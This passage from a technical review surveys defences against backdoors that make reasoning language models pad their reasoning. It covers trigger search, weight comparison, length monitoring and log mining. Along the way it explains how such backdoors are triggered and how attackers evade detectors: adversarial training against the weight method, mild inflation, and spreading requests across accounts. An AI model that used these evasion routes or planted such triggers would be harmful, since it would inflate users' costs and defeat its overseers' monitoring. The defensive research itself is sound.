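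The same weakness could affect detection of BadThink, whose trigger is a request for more careful reasoning. A penalty on words that ask for long reasoning might lower the trigger's rank, although the trigger's odd vocabulary could weaken this effect. Nobody has tested the detector on BadThink.

### General trigger search and false triggers

Most research on trigger search concerns backdoors that don't inflate computation. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, settled on two ways of detecting backdoors, trigger inversion and analysis of the weights, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). For *ToxScreen* (2026), the largest recent test of trigger inversion in language models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models comply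 with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person, but none lengthened the output.

Their most successful method was to test candidate triggers from a list. They added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. These conditions favoured the defender, because the list was certain to contain the trigger and the test placed it where it had appeared in training.

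Methods that used gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found strings that broke the model's safety training in general. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a similar result from an earlier competition, where gradient-based recovery did about as well as sampling random sentences. Response length also provides no direct gradient to follow, because it is a count of generated tokens and doesn't change smoothly with the input. *CSO-LLM* reports that a gradient-based search for backdoors in classifiers took 20 minutes, while the token-by-token version, which is the one the length detector uses, took 1,400 minutes.

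False triggers were common in ToxScreen. In one backdoored Llama model, the median harmless candidate produced the unwanted behaviour 53% of the time. In a Qwen safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was not useful evidence of a backdoor. In another Qwen model, the real trigger ranked 345th. Words such as "exhaustive" create the same problem in a search for triggers that lengthen reasoning, because they can lengthen it without a backdoor.

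Hughes and colleagues reduced the number of false triggers by measuring, inside the model, how strongly small changes to the input alter the weights' influence on the unwanted behaviour. Real triggers tended to lower this measure to less than 80% of its normal value, while most false ones did not. The measurement requires an internal direction that represents the behaviour, such as refusal. A defender would have to find such a direction for reasoning length, and the difference between terse and verbose requests used in Li and colleagues' penalty would be a natural place to start.

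Another way to narrow the search is to make the model output its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger. The method collects recurring strings and tests them for three effects typical of a trigger: they receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, they make the output more predictable, and they change the output sharply from the normal one. Khilar reports that the method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, and AI News reports that the test included 13 clean models.

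These experiments didn't include longer reasoning either. The method might suit BadThink, because its poisoned traces all begin with the same passage and the trigger could make the start of the output more predictable. BadReasoner's extra checks are harder to distinguish from normal reasoning. Deadlock should leave no triggered training examples to reproduce, because its attacker writes the trigger's effect directly into the model.

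Sampling text from a model without a prompt is also a poor way to find triggers that consist of a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 such samples was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

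A defender who has the weights can avoid running the suspect model altogether. Khilar's method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from and asks which token the changes affect most. If training taught the model to watch for a word, the matrices that process this word in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k, the method calculates

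σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

ΔW is the change in one weight matrix, x(k) is the token's representation when it reaches that matrix in the trusted base model, and the double bars denote the size of the result. The average is over the matrices that take input at the same point in a layer.

On its own, σ is a poor guide, because ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens much more than others. Two unrelated clean models gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base:

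z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token in comparisons between clean models. The method takes each token's highest z across the layers it scans, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and reports the top remaining token. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure before running it on new triggers. The procedure identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which came from two model families. These backdoors made the model sycophantic, so it agreed with a user's wrong suggestion when the trigger appeared. Khilar didn't test any effect on length.

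The method may carry over to inflation backdoors, because it looks for changes in how the model processes the trigger, and an inflation backdoor also has to recognise its trigger. It doesn't require the suspect model to generate text, so it avoids the long reasoning traces that would otherwise take up most of the compute in a search.

However, the test models had at most half a billion parameters, while most published inflation backdoors for reasoning models use models with several billion. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. The defender also needs the exact base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. The defender can train these versions, and can use a different task from the one used to train the suspect model.

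An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained models with an added penalty for any change the detector could detect. The backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same, but the detector's top token was no longer part of the trigger in either design tested. Leaving the early layers out of the backdoor training and then changing them randomly worked equally well.

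### Comparing a download with the official checkpoint

Deadlock, at least in its published form, should be much easier to find in the weights than an ordinary backdoor. A model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, to represent each input token, and Zhang and colleagues overwrite only the trigger's row. Subtracting the official weights from the suspect weights should therefore leave a single nonzero row, whose position identifies the trigger. The defender can then put that token in front of a few questions and see whether the model stops generating.

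This is an inference from how the attack works. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the comparison, though they suggest that a defence may have to identify and unlearn the altered embedding. Khilar describes related evidence from BERT, an older language model, in which a method called E-PUR scored each word by how far its embedding had moved, adjusted for how common the word was. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words less than 0.1. Khilar's own method would miss Deadlock, because it examines the later matrices and assumes that the embeddings haven't changed.

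Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who presents the model as an improved version. Further training would then make the comparison less clear, but the altered row might still stand out. A string such as "!!!!!" is rare in ordinary text, so legitimate training would probably not change its embedding much. Converting the file to a lower numerical precision would also create small differences throughout, and the defender would have to look for an unusually large one.

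A defender without an official copy of the model could put each token in the vocabulary before the same easy question and stop each response at a modest limit. Deadlock needs only one token as its trigger, so a single pass through the vocabulary should find it. The pass has to include punctuation and foreign scripts. Li and colleagues scan only English tokens, which would exclude the Cyrillic letters in the disguised "Hi".

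Subtracting the official model's weights from a copy's weights is unlikely to reveal the trigger for BadThink or BadReasoner, because fine-tuning spreads changes over many weights. It can still show that a supposedly identical copy differs from the official version, which is reason enough to download the official one instead.

### From short summaries to long reasoning

Li and colleagues' detector is the only one of these methods that has been tested on a length backdoor, and only on summaries of at most a few hundred tokens. Even on these short outputs, the search is slow. One scan of all single tokens takes 12 to 17 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one Nvidia A100 processor. Reaching a three-token trigger takes up to 51 scans, or 10 to 14 hours. Calibration on ten copies adds 210 scans, for a total of two to three days. Li and colleagues' formula appears to omit the final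 round, in which the search tries a fourth token and finds no improvement. Including that round would add 40 scans.

Even these times seem to come from scans that used very few documents per candidate. Scoring 41,000 tokens on 150 documents each would require more than 6 million summaries, or about 6,000 a second for 17 minutes, which one processor couldn't do with a model of that size.

Reasoning traces would make the search much slower. If the average output were ten times as long, one scan would take at least two to three hours, the search for a three-token trigger four to six days, and the whole procedure three to four weeks on one processor. Li and colleagues note that the work can be divided among several processors, but the total amount of computation stays the same. Longer triggers would require more scans, 141 for a five-token phrase and 541 for a ten-token phrase.

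A defender could save much of this time by cutting each trace off at, say, twice its usual length. This would show only whether a candidate trigger had at least doubled the trace, which is enough for a first screening. The shortcut is untested and could miss backdoors designed to lengthen traces only slightly.

Trace length can also vary between runs of the same question. With 41,000 candidates and one run each, many of the highest scores would be due to chance. Repeating every candidate would multiply the computation, so it would make more sense to screen all candidates once and then repeat only the few hundred highest-scoring ones on new questions.

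The penalty also needs a new definition for reasoning. In the summary experiments, Li and colleagues had two clear instructions, terse and verbose, with reference summaries for both. A defender might instead use requests to think briefly and to think at length, but it is unknown whether the difference they produce inside the model separates triggers from ordinary requests.

A token search also has to find part of the trigger before it can find the rest. In the published example, "seriously" scored well without "Tell me", so the search could build on it. If a phrase has no effect until all its words are present, none of those words will reach the top ten except by luck.

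If the trigger is a style of wording, there may be no useful tokens for a defender to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, assuming the defender already knows the unwanted behaviour. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes to infer the trigger. This worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues had partial success with a backdoor triggered by names for Joe Biden, which "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated up to 97% of the time. A defender who found these names would learn the general category of the trigger but not its exact wording, which could be enough to reject the model.

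## Watching reasoning length against an expected budget

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still look for its effect in live traffic, using the budget-aware monitoring that Liu and colleagues suggest. Research on predicting response length supplies most of the parts for a working procedure:

1. For each request, record the reasoning tokens, the other output tokens and the delay, together with the model version, the settings and the prompt template.
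2. Predict the normal length for a request of this kind.
3. Score how far the actual length exceeds the prediction, on a logarithmic scale.
4. Raise an alarm if the score is extreme for that kind of request, then check whether the answer is any better for the extra reasoning.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure on an inflation backdoor.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends tracking prompt sizes, tokens per request and cost to catch denial-of-service attacks. To catch inflation backdoors, the log should also count input and output tokens separately. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that output made up only 2.5–3.6% of a coding agent's tokens but 50–54% of its costs, because agents reread large amounts of text, which is billed at a low price. If the output doubled, the total token count would rise by less than 4%, but the bill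 would rise by about half. Monitoring delay matters most for agents, since a tampered agent can wait on a tool while writing almost nothing.

### Scoring a request

A simple score is the number of doublings above the normal length:

score = log₂(T ÷ M)

T is the number of reasoning tokens the model used, and M is the median for ordinary requests of the same kind. A score of 0 means the reasoning is the normal length, 1 means it is twice that length, and 2 means it is four times that length.

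Suppose a model normally uses 300 tokens on a grade-school sum but this time uses 10,000. The score is log₂(10,000 ÷ 300), or about 5.1. If the alarm threshold is 2.5, a score that only one in a thousand clean requests of this kind exceeds, the monitor raises an alarm. A competition problem with a median of 5,000 tokens might also take 10,000, but it would score only 1.0 and pass.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, found that token use rises roughly exponentially as questions get harder. Equal steps in difficulty therefore add about equal amounts to the logarithm of the length, so one logarithmic scale can serve both easy and hard questions.

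Very short responses can score high even when they waste few tokens. A response that grows from 10 tokens to 80 scores 3.0 but wastes only 70 tokens. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that run up the bills of tool-using agents, addresses a similar problem in its alarm for growing prompts. The alarm is based on growth relative to the first prompt but ignores any increase of 2,000 tokens or less. A monitor for reasoning length could also ignore increases below a set number of tokens.

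The same padding scores lower on harder questions. An extra 9,700 tokens gives a score of 5.1 on the 300-token sum but only 1.6 on the 5,000-token competition problem.

### Why one global threshold fails

Aziz and Kibria tested two simple length rules as baselines for their monitor, which reads the reasoning text. The token-budget rule flags any output longer than the 99th percentile of a clean sample, and the length-anomaly rule flags any more than three standard deviations above the sample's mean length. The table shows the share of responses that each rule flagged on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

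| Requests | Average inflation | Token-budget rule | Length-anomaly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink decoy | 22.8 times | 100% | 100% |
| ExtendAttack decoy | 22.5 times | 100% | 100% |
| Decoy on the user's topic | 11.9 times | 94% | 99% |
| Decoy aligned with the user's task | 2.2 times | 3% | 10% |
| Clean question answering (SQuAD) | – | 1% | 1% |
| Clean coding (HumanEval) | – | 69% | 80% |
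| Clean grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | – | 0% | 0% |
| Clean news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | – | 0% | 1% |

Both rules caught every attack of the two published kinds, but they also flagged most of the harmless coding answers. The thresholds came from short question answering, where this model averages 357 tokens, and ordinary coding answers are longer. A single threshold high enough to avoid flagging them would let an attacker inflate short answers up to that threshold without being detected.

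The calibration sample was also small, at 50 SQuAD questions, so the 99th percentile is roughly the longest length in the sample. Aziz and Kibria calibrated their own monitor on a mixture of all four tasks and didn't test the length rules with a separate threshold for each task. The 69% and 80% figures are therefore good evidence against borrowing a threshold from another task, but they don't show how well a properly calibrated length monitor would do.

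The perfect catch rate also depends on the attack's strength. When Liu and colleagues ran OverThink against a 14-billion-parameter model, only 20% of the model's traces were more than twice as long as the clean median, so even a threshold of twice that median would have missed the other 80%.

### Predicting the normal length

The simplest length prediction is the median for each type of task. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested one constant length per category on a Qwen model that doesn't produce long reasoning traces. The average error was 60 tokens for mathematics and 265 for chat. A trained predictor roughly halved these errors, to 30 and 114. Task type is therefore a reasonable start for uniform work such as school arithmetic, but chat needs a prediction for each prompt.

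Wang and colleagues train their predictor on the median response length across several runs of each prompt, since a few very long responses can pull the mean far from the usual length. The median also suits a defender whose logs may already contain triggered requests, because it barely changes if these are rare. A trigger that many honest users type could still shift the median noticeably.

Reasoning length is harder to predict because, as *OUTLETS* (2026) notes, reasoning models' outputs are longer and more variable. Even so, *Fuel Gauge* (2026) found that models that reason about images and text write longer traces on questions they are less likely to get right, and argues that the prompt alone should be enough to predict the length. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports an average error of 27% when predicting length on 8,192 unseen mathematics prompts before the model had written anything.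 An error of that size would change the score by less than half a point.

The error fell to 15% when the predictor could also read part of the response. This extra information could harm a security monitor, though, because a predictor given several hundred tokens of padding may correctly forecast a long trace, and the score would look normal. Wang and colleagues' method carries a similar risk because it reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, which in a backdoored model may already reflect the trigger. A safer predictor would read only the prompt text and learn from a clean model, or from requests the defender has good reason to trust.

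Predictions of reasoning length also need to be specific to the model. According to *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency that now covers models such as GPT-5.5, the GPT family uses more tokens as problems get harder, while Gemini models stay near 20,000 tokens across most of the difficulty range and then jump abruptly to their limit. A monitor that predicts length from difficulty would work for GPT but could flag Gemini's jump as an attack.

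The expected budget can also depend on whether a request states its settings explicitly. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) compared requests to Claude Sonnet 5 that explicitly asked for high reasoning effort with requests that left the setting out. The documentation gives high as the default, so the two should have behaved alike. But the explicit requests cost about 15% more on average, though this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 28%. A software update that starts stating the default could therefore shift the baseline.

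Token use is hard to predict for coding agents. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared token use on 500 software problems with experts' estimates of how long each would take a person. The rank correlation was only 0.32, and 6.7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. The models' own advance forecasts were little better, with a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and were systematically too low.

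### How much clean lengths vary

Even a perfect prediction of the median length would not account for variation between runs. Wang and colleagues show six example prompts for which the longest run was two to four times the median. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the longest of four runs on the same task typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) traces part of this variation in reasoning models to the first token. Replacing that token with one associated with longer reasoning lengthened what the model wrote later, even when the text in between stayed the same.

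If the same prompt recurs often, the defender can measure this variation directly. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) score each response by how many standard deviations its length is from the mean for that prompt. Long responses to hard problems then don't automatically count as outliers.

When each prompt appears only once, the monitor must also allow for differences between questions. Moon measured the cost of clean calls on the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. The prompts are short, so cost should roughly follow output length.

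| Model and effort setting | Median cost | 95th percentile ÷ median | Maximum ÷ median | Score of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default | $0.018 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default | $0.041 | 6.0 | 13.0 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | $0.042 | 7.6 | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, default | $0.105 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 4.2 |

BadThink's inflation ratios on MATH-500 correspond to scores of 2.8 to 4.2. If the model's clean traces varied in length as much as Fable 5's, a monitor that knew only the task type couldn't reliably tell inflated traces from clean ones. Detection should be much easier on GSM8K, where BadThink would score 4.9 to 6.0. Clean lengths probably also vary less on such simple questions.

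Ordinary overthinking is part of this baseline. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut clean traces at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each partial trace. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked. The share ranged from 57% on AIME problems to 79% on the easier MATH-500. It was 92% for one Qwen model on MATH-500, and a trace with that much excess is 12.5 times as long as necessary.

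The monitor should therefore compare a trace with the model's normal length, even if that length is wasteful. If it used the minimum necessary length, the clean Qwen model would look about as inflated on MATH-500 as a model with BadThink. The defender also can't subtract a standard allowance for waste, because waste varies between models and runs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B spent only 45% of its tokens past the peak on the same benchmark, and this share differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two runs of the same model on the same question.

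### Rare triggers and false alarms

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 contains the trigger, and that the monitor flags every triggered request and 1% of clean ones. Then 10,000 requests will produce one real alarm and about 100 false ones. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, finding one triggered request takes more than eight hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, and measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of clean requests.

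Grouping alarms by customer makes them much more useful. At the same rates, a service with 1,000 customers who each send 1,000 requests a day would get about 10,000 false alarms a day, or ten per customer, along with 100 real ones. If a single attacker sends all 100 triggered requests, that account will have about 109 alarms. The defender could investigate only accounts with 25 or more alarms in a day. Across the whole service, false alarms alone would bring an account to that threshold about once every three weeks.

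This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent and spread evenly across accounts. In practice, a customer who submits olympiad problems will trigger many false alarms every day, so it is better to compare each account with its own history.

The best grouping depends on how the trigger reaches the model:

- If the attacker sends it, as in BadReasoner's scenario, the alarms should cluster by account.
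- If a plug-in inserts it, they should cluster by prompt template.
- If it sits in retrieved text, they should cluster by document or website. Decoy tasks would show up here as well.

An attacker with 100 accounts could send one triggered request from each, so the alarms would not cluster in any one account. A trigger that honest users type would also spread alarms across accounts, adding an average of only 0.1 per customer in this example. The defender would then have to look at the wording of the flagged requests.

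### Hard caps on tokens

A hard cap stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, whatever the reason for the length. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway that reserves a token allowance before each of an agent's model calls and records the actual use afterwards. The gateway also enforces time limits and a maximum number of calls, so a tool that uses no tokens can't run indefinitely. *Persistent Billable State* keeps its fixed token budgets separate from its alarm for unusual growth. A cap works even if the defender doesn't know an attack is under way, but it doesn't identify a backdoor.

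A token cap may limit the damage only loosely. At $10 per million tokens, a cap of 16,384 tokens limits a request's output cost to about 16 cents, but BadThink's 10,000-token trace would fit under it. A much lower cap would cut off the padding, but also many legitimate answers.

In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models trained to reason efficiently had median response lengths of about 5,000 and 5,300 tokens, but 12% and 14% of their responses reached the cap of 16,384. Although some of these may have been stuck in unproductive reasoning, a cap at three times the median would clearly interrupt many clean responses.

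With BadThink, a cap could also leave the user without an answer. The padding comes first, so the model may reach the cap before it starts on the problem. The bill would be smaller, but the user would have to try again.

Guan and colleagues calculated the best possible results for caps chosen separately for each question. Accuracy at the end of a trace was on average nine points below its peak, so a well-placed cap could reduce token use and improve answers. But choosing these ideal caps requires knowing which partial traces lead to the right answer, and the practical method the researchers tested did not match those results. A cap at several times the predicted length is more realistic, provided that the user can request more.

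Caps also distort the data for the alarm. In the study of 16,384-token responses, the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles all equal the cap. An alarm for lengths above the 99th percentile would almost never go off, even if a backdoor sent every triggered request to the cap. The monitor should therefore track the share of requests that reach the cap, separately for each task and account.

### Small increases and better answers

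An attacker can stay below the threshold by adding less reasoning. On GSM8K, the traces of BadReasoner's 7-billion-parameter model are only 1.2 times as long with one trigger keyword as without any, and 1.8 times as long with two. These increases are smaller than the two- to fourfold differences that Wang and colleagues saw between clean runs of a single prompt. The decoy attack with 2.2-fold inflation presents the same difficulty, and the length rules almost always missed it.

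A mild effect is easier to see across many requests. If clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a single score of 1.2 is unremarkable. But the average of 25 independent requests has a standard error of 0.2, so an average of 1.2 is six standard errors above normal. This works if the defender groups requests by something related to the trigger, such as the account that sends it. Otherwise, clean requests will dilute the effect.

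The last step of the procedure, checking whether the answer is any better, is of limited use because longer reasoning often does improve answers. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ran the same small Qwen model with its reasoning mode on and off. Accuracy was 77.1% with reasoning, using an average of 8,728 tokens, and 53.0% without it, using an average of 1,943. A backdoor that adds real checks can also raise accuracy, as BadReasoner's gains suggest. A monitor that flags long reasoning only when accuracy stays the same would miss such an attack.

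The same requirement would also let through many false alarms, because extra reasoning often doesn't improve a clean model's answers. Guan and colleagues found that later reasoning steps mostly left accuracy unchanged. Lee and colleagues grouped 960 clean traces by length and found that accuracy fell steadily as traces got longer, presumably in part because harder problems take more reasoning.

For most live requests, the defender doesn't know the right answer. Software tests can check code, and a second run with a lower reasoning setting can show whether a shorter trace gives the same answer. This comparison is best used to rank alarms. If the answers match, the extra tokens were probably wasted and the case deserves an earlier look, but a different answer shouldn't clear the request.

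### When only the count is visible

A customer who can't see the reasoning trace can still calculate the score from the reported number of reasoning tokens. From these counts, the customer can tell whether a request used far more tokens than similar ones, whether the increase recurs, and whether it is tied to a particular account or template, but not whether the model was padding, working through a decoy task or solving a hard problem. A sudden rise across all requests is more likely to come from a new model version or a changed default setting than from a trigger, which should affect only some requests.

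Researchers have also developed audits for hidden token counts, mainly to catch providers that overcharge. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an audit should check whether the count is reasonable for the prompt and answer, and whether the hidden tokens contributed to the result. *CoIn* (2025) gives a third-party auditor numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens to verify their number and relevance. It detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in its own tests. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer, an approach closely related to budget-aware monitoring.

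These audits are meant to detect false bills. With an inflation backdoor, the model does generate the extra tokens, so an honest provider's count is correct. CoIn might accept the padding if it stays on topic. A length estimate could flag the request, but it wouldn't distinguish a backdoor from a false bill. Hoque and colleagues add that current audits rely on evidence from the provider, and that independent proof would require secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or a third party that runs the request again. Such proof could rule out a false bill, but the customer would still have to find out why the model wrote so much.

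## Mining request logs for phrases that go with long reasoning

A length monitor can show which requests took too much reasoning, but not which words in them were responsible. Trigger mining searches the logs for those words. Liu and colleagues proposed the method without testing it, and nobody has tested it on an inflation backdoor since. The best evidence comes from related work on finding triggers in training data.

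A full procedure would have four steps:

1. Extract every short word sequence from the prompts, including templates and retrieved documents.
2. For each sequence, test whether the requests that contain it are among the longest of their kind more often than chance would explain.
3. Correct for the number of sequences tested.
4. Insert the surviving phrases into fresh prompts, and remove them from the logged ones, to see whether they cause the extra length.

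The defender should extract sequences from the prompt exactly as the model received it, because standard text cleaning would delete punctuation such as Deadlock's exclamation marks. Recording how often a word occurs in each prompt also helps, because BadReasoner's effect grows with repetition. Setting a high minimum frequency would discard a deliberately rare trigger such as BadThink's, but with a low minimum, the list gets long quickly. A single 500-word prompt contains 2,490 sequences of one to five words.

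### A million candidate phrases

Suppose the defender tests one million phrases from the log and accepts a 5% chance of flagging at least one by mistake. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A phrase is then flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.05 ÷ 1,000,000, or 5 in 100 million.

A strong backdoor might put every triggered request in the longest 1%. A phrase unrelated to length has a 1% chance of landing there each time it appears. If it appears three times, the probability that all three land there is 0.01³, or one in a million, which is still too high to pass the threshold. With a fourth appearance, the probability drops to 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million, which passes.

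If the inflation is mild and the triggered requests only reach the longest 20%, the defender needs eleven appearances of the phrase. The probability that all eleven fall in that group by chance is 0.2¹¹, or about 2 in 100 million, compared with about 10 in 100 million for ten appearances. A defender who doesn't know how strong the backdoor is can use both cut-offs. That doubles the number of tests and halves the threshold to 2.5 in 100 million, but eleven appearances are still enough for the 20% cut-off and four for the other.

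These are best cases, in which every request containing the phrase leads to long reasoning. A phrase that appears in 100 requests is detected only if at least 11 of them are among the longest 1%. A weak backdoor that raises the share of requests with its trigger phrase in the longest 20% from 20% to 40% typically takes more than a hundred appearances to detect.

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary because it counts many phrases that are too rare to pass however long their requests are. Llinares-López, Papaxanthos and colleagues (2015) explain in *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* that these phrases can be left out of the number of tests. If only 40,000 of the million phrases appear nine or more times, counting just those gives a threshold of 1.25 in a million, and a phrase that appears nine times now passes if all nine are in the longest 20% of requests.

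Phrases also overlap. "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations" contains ten sequences of one to four words, which the Bonferroni correction treats as ten unrelated tests. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to account for this overlap. To apply it to a request log, the defender would shuffle the reasoning lengths among the requests, leave the prompts unchanged, and record the smallest p-value of any phrase. After 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles, the defender would set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the recorded p-values fall below.

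A defender could also tolerate some false phrases and limit only their expected share of the flagged phrases, known as the false discovery rate. *An Efficient Rigorous Approach for Identifying Statistically Significant Frequent Itemsets* (2010) mentions this rate as a less conservative target than the chance of flagging any false phrase. It seems a better fit here because the insertion test will remove false phrases later.

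### Repeated templates and busy customers

Raising 0.01 to the fourth power assumes that the four requests are independent, which they often aren't in real logs. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026) describes requests that share a fixed system prompt or set of worked examples, conversations that resend their history at every turn, and agents whose sub-agents replay the same opening in parallel. A phrase from one conversation can therefore appear in dozens of logged requests.

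*ServeGen* (2025) analysed billions of requests to a large cloud provider over four months and found that a few top clients caused most of the bursts and shifts in length. If one of these clients submits hard problems through a template, every phrase in the template will go with long reasoning.

In the worst case, four long requests from one conversation provide only as much evidence as a single observation with a probability of 0.01. Among a million unrelated phrases, about 10,000 would reach that level by chance. The defender should therefore count each phrase once per conversation or template, and preferably once per account.

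Counting all of an account's requests as one makes an attacker with a single account harder to find. The defender can compensate by comparing that account's requests with and without the phrase. If a plug-in puts the trigger into every request, however, there are no requests without it to compare, and every phrase in the plug-in's template gets the same score. The defender can then distinguish the trigger from the other phrases only by running an experiment.

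### Honest phrases that lengthen reasoning

Phrases such as "prove that" and "check every step" should lengthen a clean model's trace too, and hard questions share vocabulary with one another. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, used word statistics to find language that predicts long output without any planted backdoor. Text that seemed to demand more reasoning reliably lengthened the output, but arbitrary text didn't. This suggests that mining can find phrases that go with long reasoning, but many of them will be unrelated to any backdoor.

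*Competency Problems* (2021) shows that if there is any bias in how people collect a dataset, spurious word associations are more likely to be statistically significant as the dataset grows. For example, if 1.2% of the requests containing a phrase are in the top 1% for reasoning length, the phrase would typically pass the significance threshold after about 70,000 appearances. The defender should therefore require a large effect as well as statistical significance.

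Comparing requests only with others of the same task type removes much of the confusion between phrases that trigger long reasoning and phrases that are simply common in hard tasks. Suppose a log has 90,000 chat requests and 10,000 competition mathematics problems, and the 1% of requests with the longest reasoning consists of 950 mathematics problems and 50 chats. "Prove that" appears in 500 of the mathematics problems, and 48 of those are in the longest 1%. That rate of 9.6% is nearly ten times the rate for the whole log, but almost the same as the 9.5% rate for all the mathematics problems.

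Llinares-López and colleagues use a standard test that makes this comparison within each group and combines the results:

T = ( Σᵢ (aᵢ − γᵢxᵢ) )² ÷ Σᵢ γᵢ(1 − γᵢ)xᵢ(1 − xᵢ/nᵢ)

For task i, nᵢ is the number of requests, xᵢ the number that contain the phrase, γᵢ the share of those nᵢ requests that are long, and aᵢ the number that are long and contain the phrase. If the phrase had no effect, we would expect γᵢxᵢ of the requests containing it to be long. With one million phrases, T has to exceed about 30. "Prove that" scores about 375 if the defender ignores the task, but 0.006 if they compare requests within the same task. The test relies on a large-sample approximation, so a phrase that appears only four times needs an exact calculation.

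Difficulty also varies within a task. The defender can control for this with a clean reference model, which should also produce a long trace on a hard problem. The defender only needs to rerun the requests that contain a surviving phrase and a matched sample of requests without it.

### Inserting and removing the phrase

An association in the logs can't show that a phrase causes long reasoning. To find out, the defender can reuse the phrase test from pre-deployment screening, with fresh, easy questions, on both the suspect model and a clean one. The quantity of interest is the extra lengthening in the suspect model:

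excess = log₂(suspect with ÷ suspect without) − log₂(clean with ÷ clean without)

Here are two invented cases, with lengths in tokens:

| Phrase | Suspect, without → with | Clean, without → with | Excess doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "check every step" | 300 → 600 | 280 → 560 | 0 |
| Planted trigger | 300 → 2,400 | 280 → 300 | 2.9 |

In Li and colleagues' summarising models, this comparison would rule out "exhaustive" as a trigger and keep "Tell me seriously" as a candidate. It would also distinguish a trigger from recurring decoy text, which made untampered models reason more at every effort setting in the *OverThink* (2025) tests.

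The test is inexpensive because mining has already narrowed the list of phrases. If 50 phrases remain, the corrected significance threshold is 0.05 ÷ 50, or 0.001. If a phrase has no effect, the probability that ten fresh questions all show a positive excess is 0.5¹⁰, just under that threshold. Running each phrase three times on each of 20 questions, plus three runs of each question without a phrase, produces 3,060 responses per model. At 300 tokens per response and $10 per million tokens, that costs about $9, though real triggers would raise the cost by lengthening responses.

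The defender can also delete the phrase from a logged prompt, or swap it for neutral words of similar length, and check whether the reasoning trace gets shorter. The defender has to compare the result with a new run of the original prompt, not with the length in the log, because the requests were chosen for their long traces. Some of those traces were long by chance and would tend to be shorter on a second run even with the phrase still there.

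Adding a phrase to a fresh question and removing it from the logged prompt can give conflicting results. A phrase that works only at the start of a prompt, or only alongside another phrase, may do nothing in a fresh question, yet removing it from the logged prompt may shorten the reasoning trace. Removing part of a longer trigger may have no effect if the rest still activates the backdoor. It therefore makes sense to remove the longest suspicious passage first and then narrow it down.

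A customer of a hosted service may have no clean version of the model for comparison. Another vendor's model can serve as a rough control, but models respond differently to the same instruction, so slightly longer reasoning would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

### Evidence from poisoned training data

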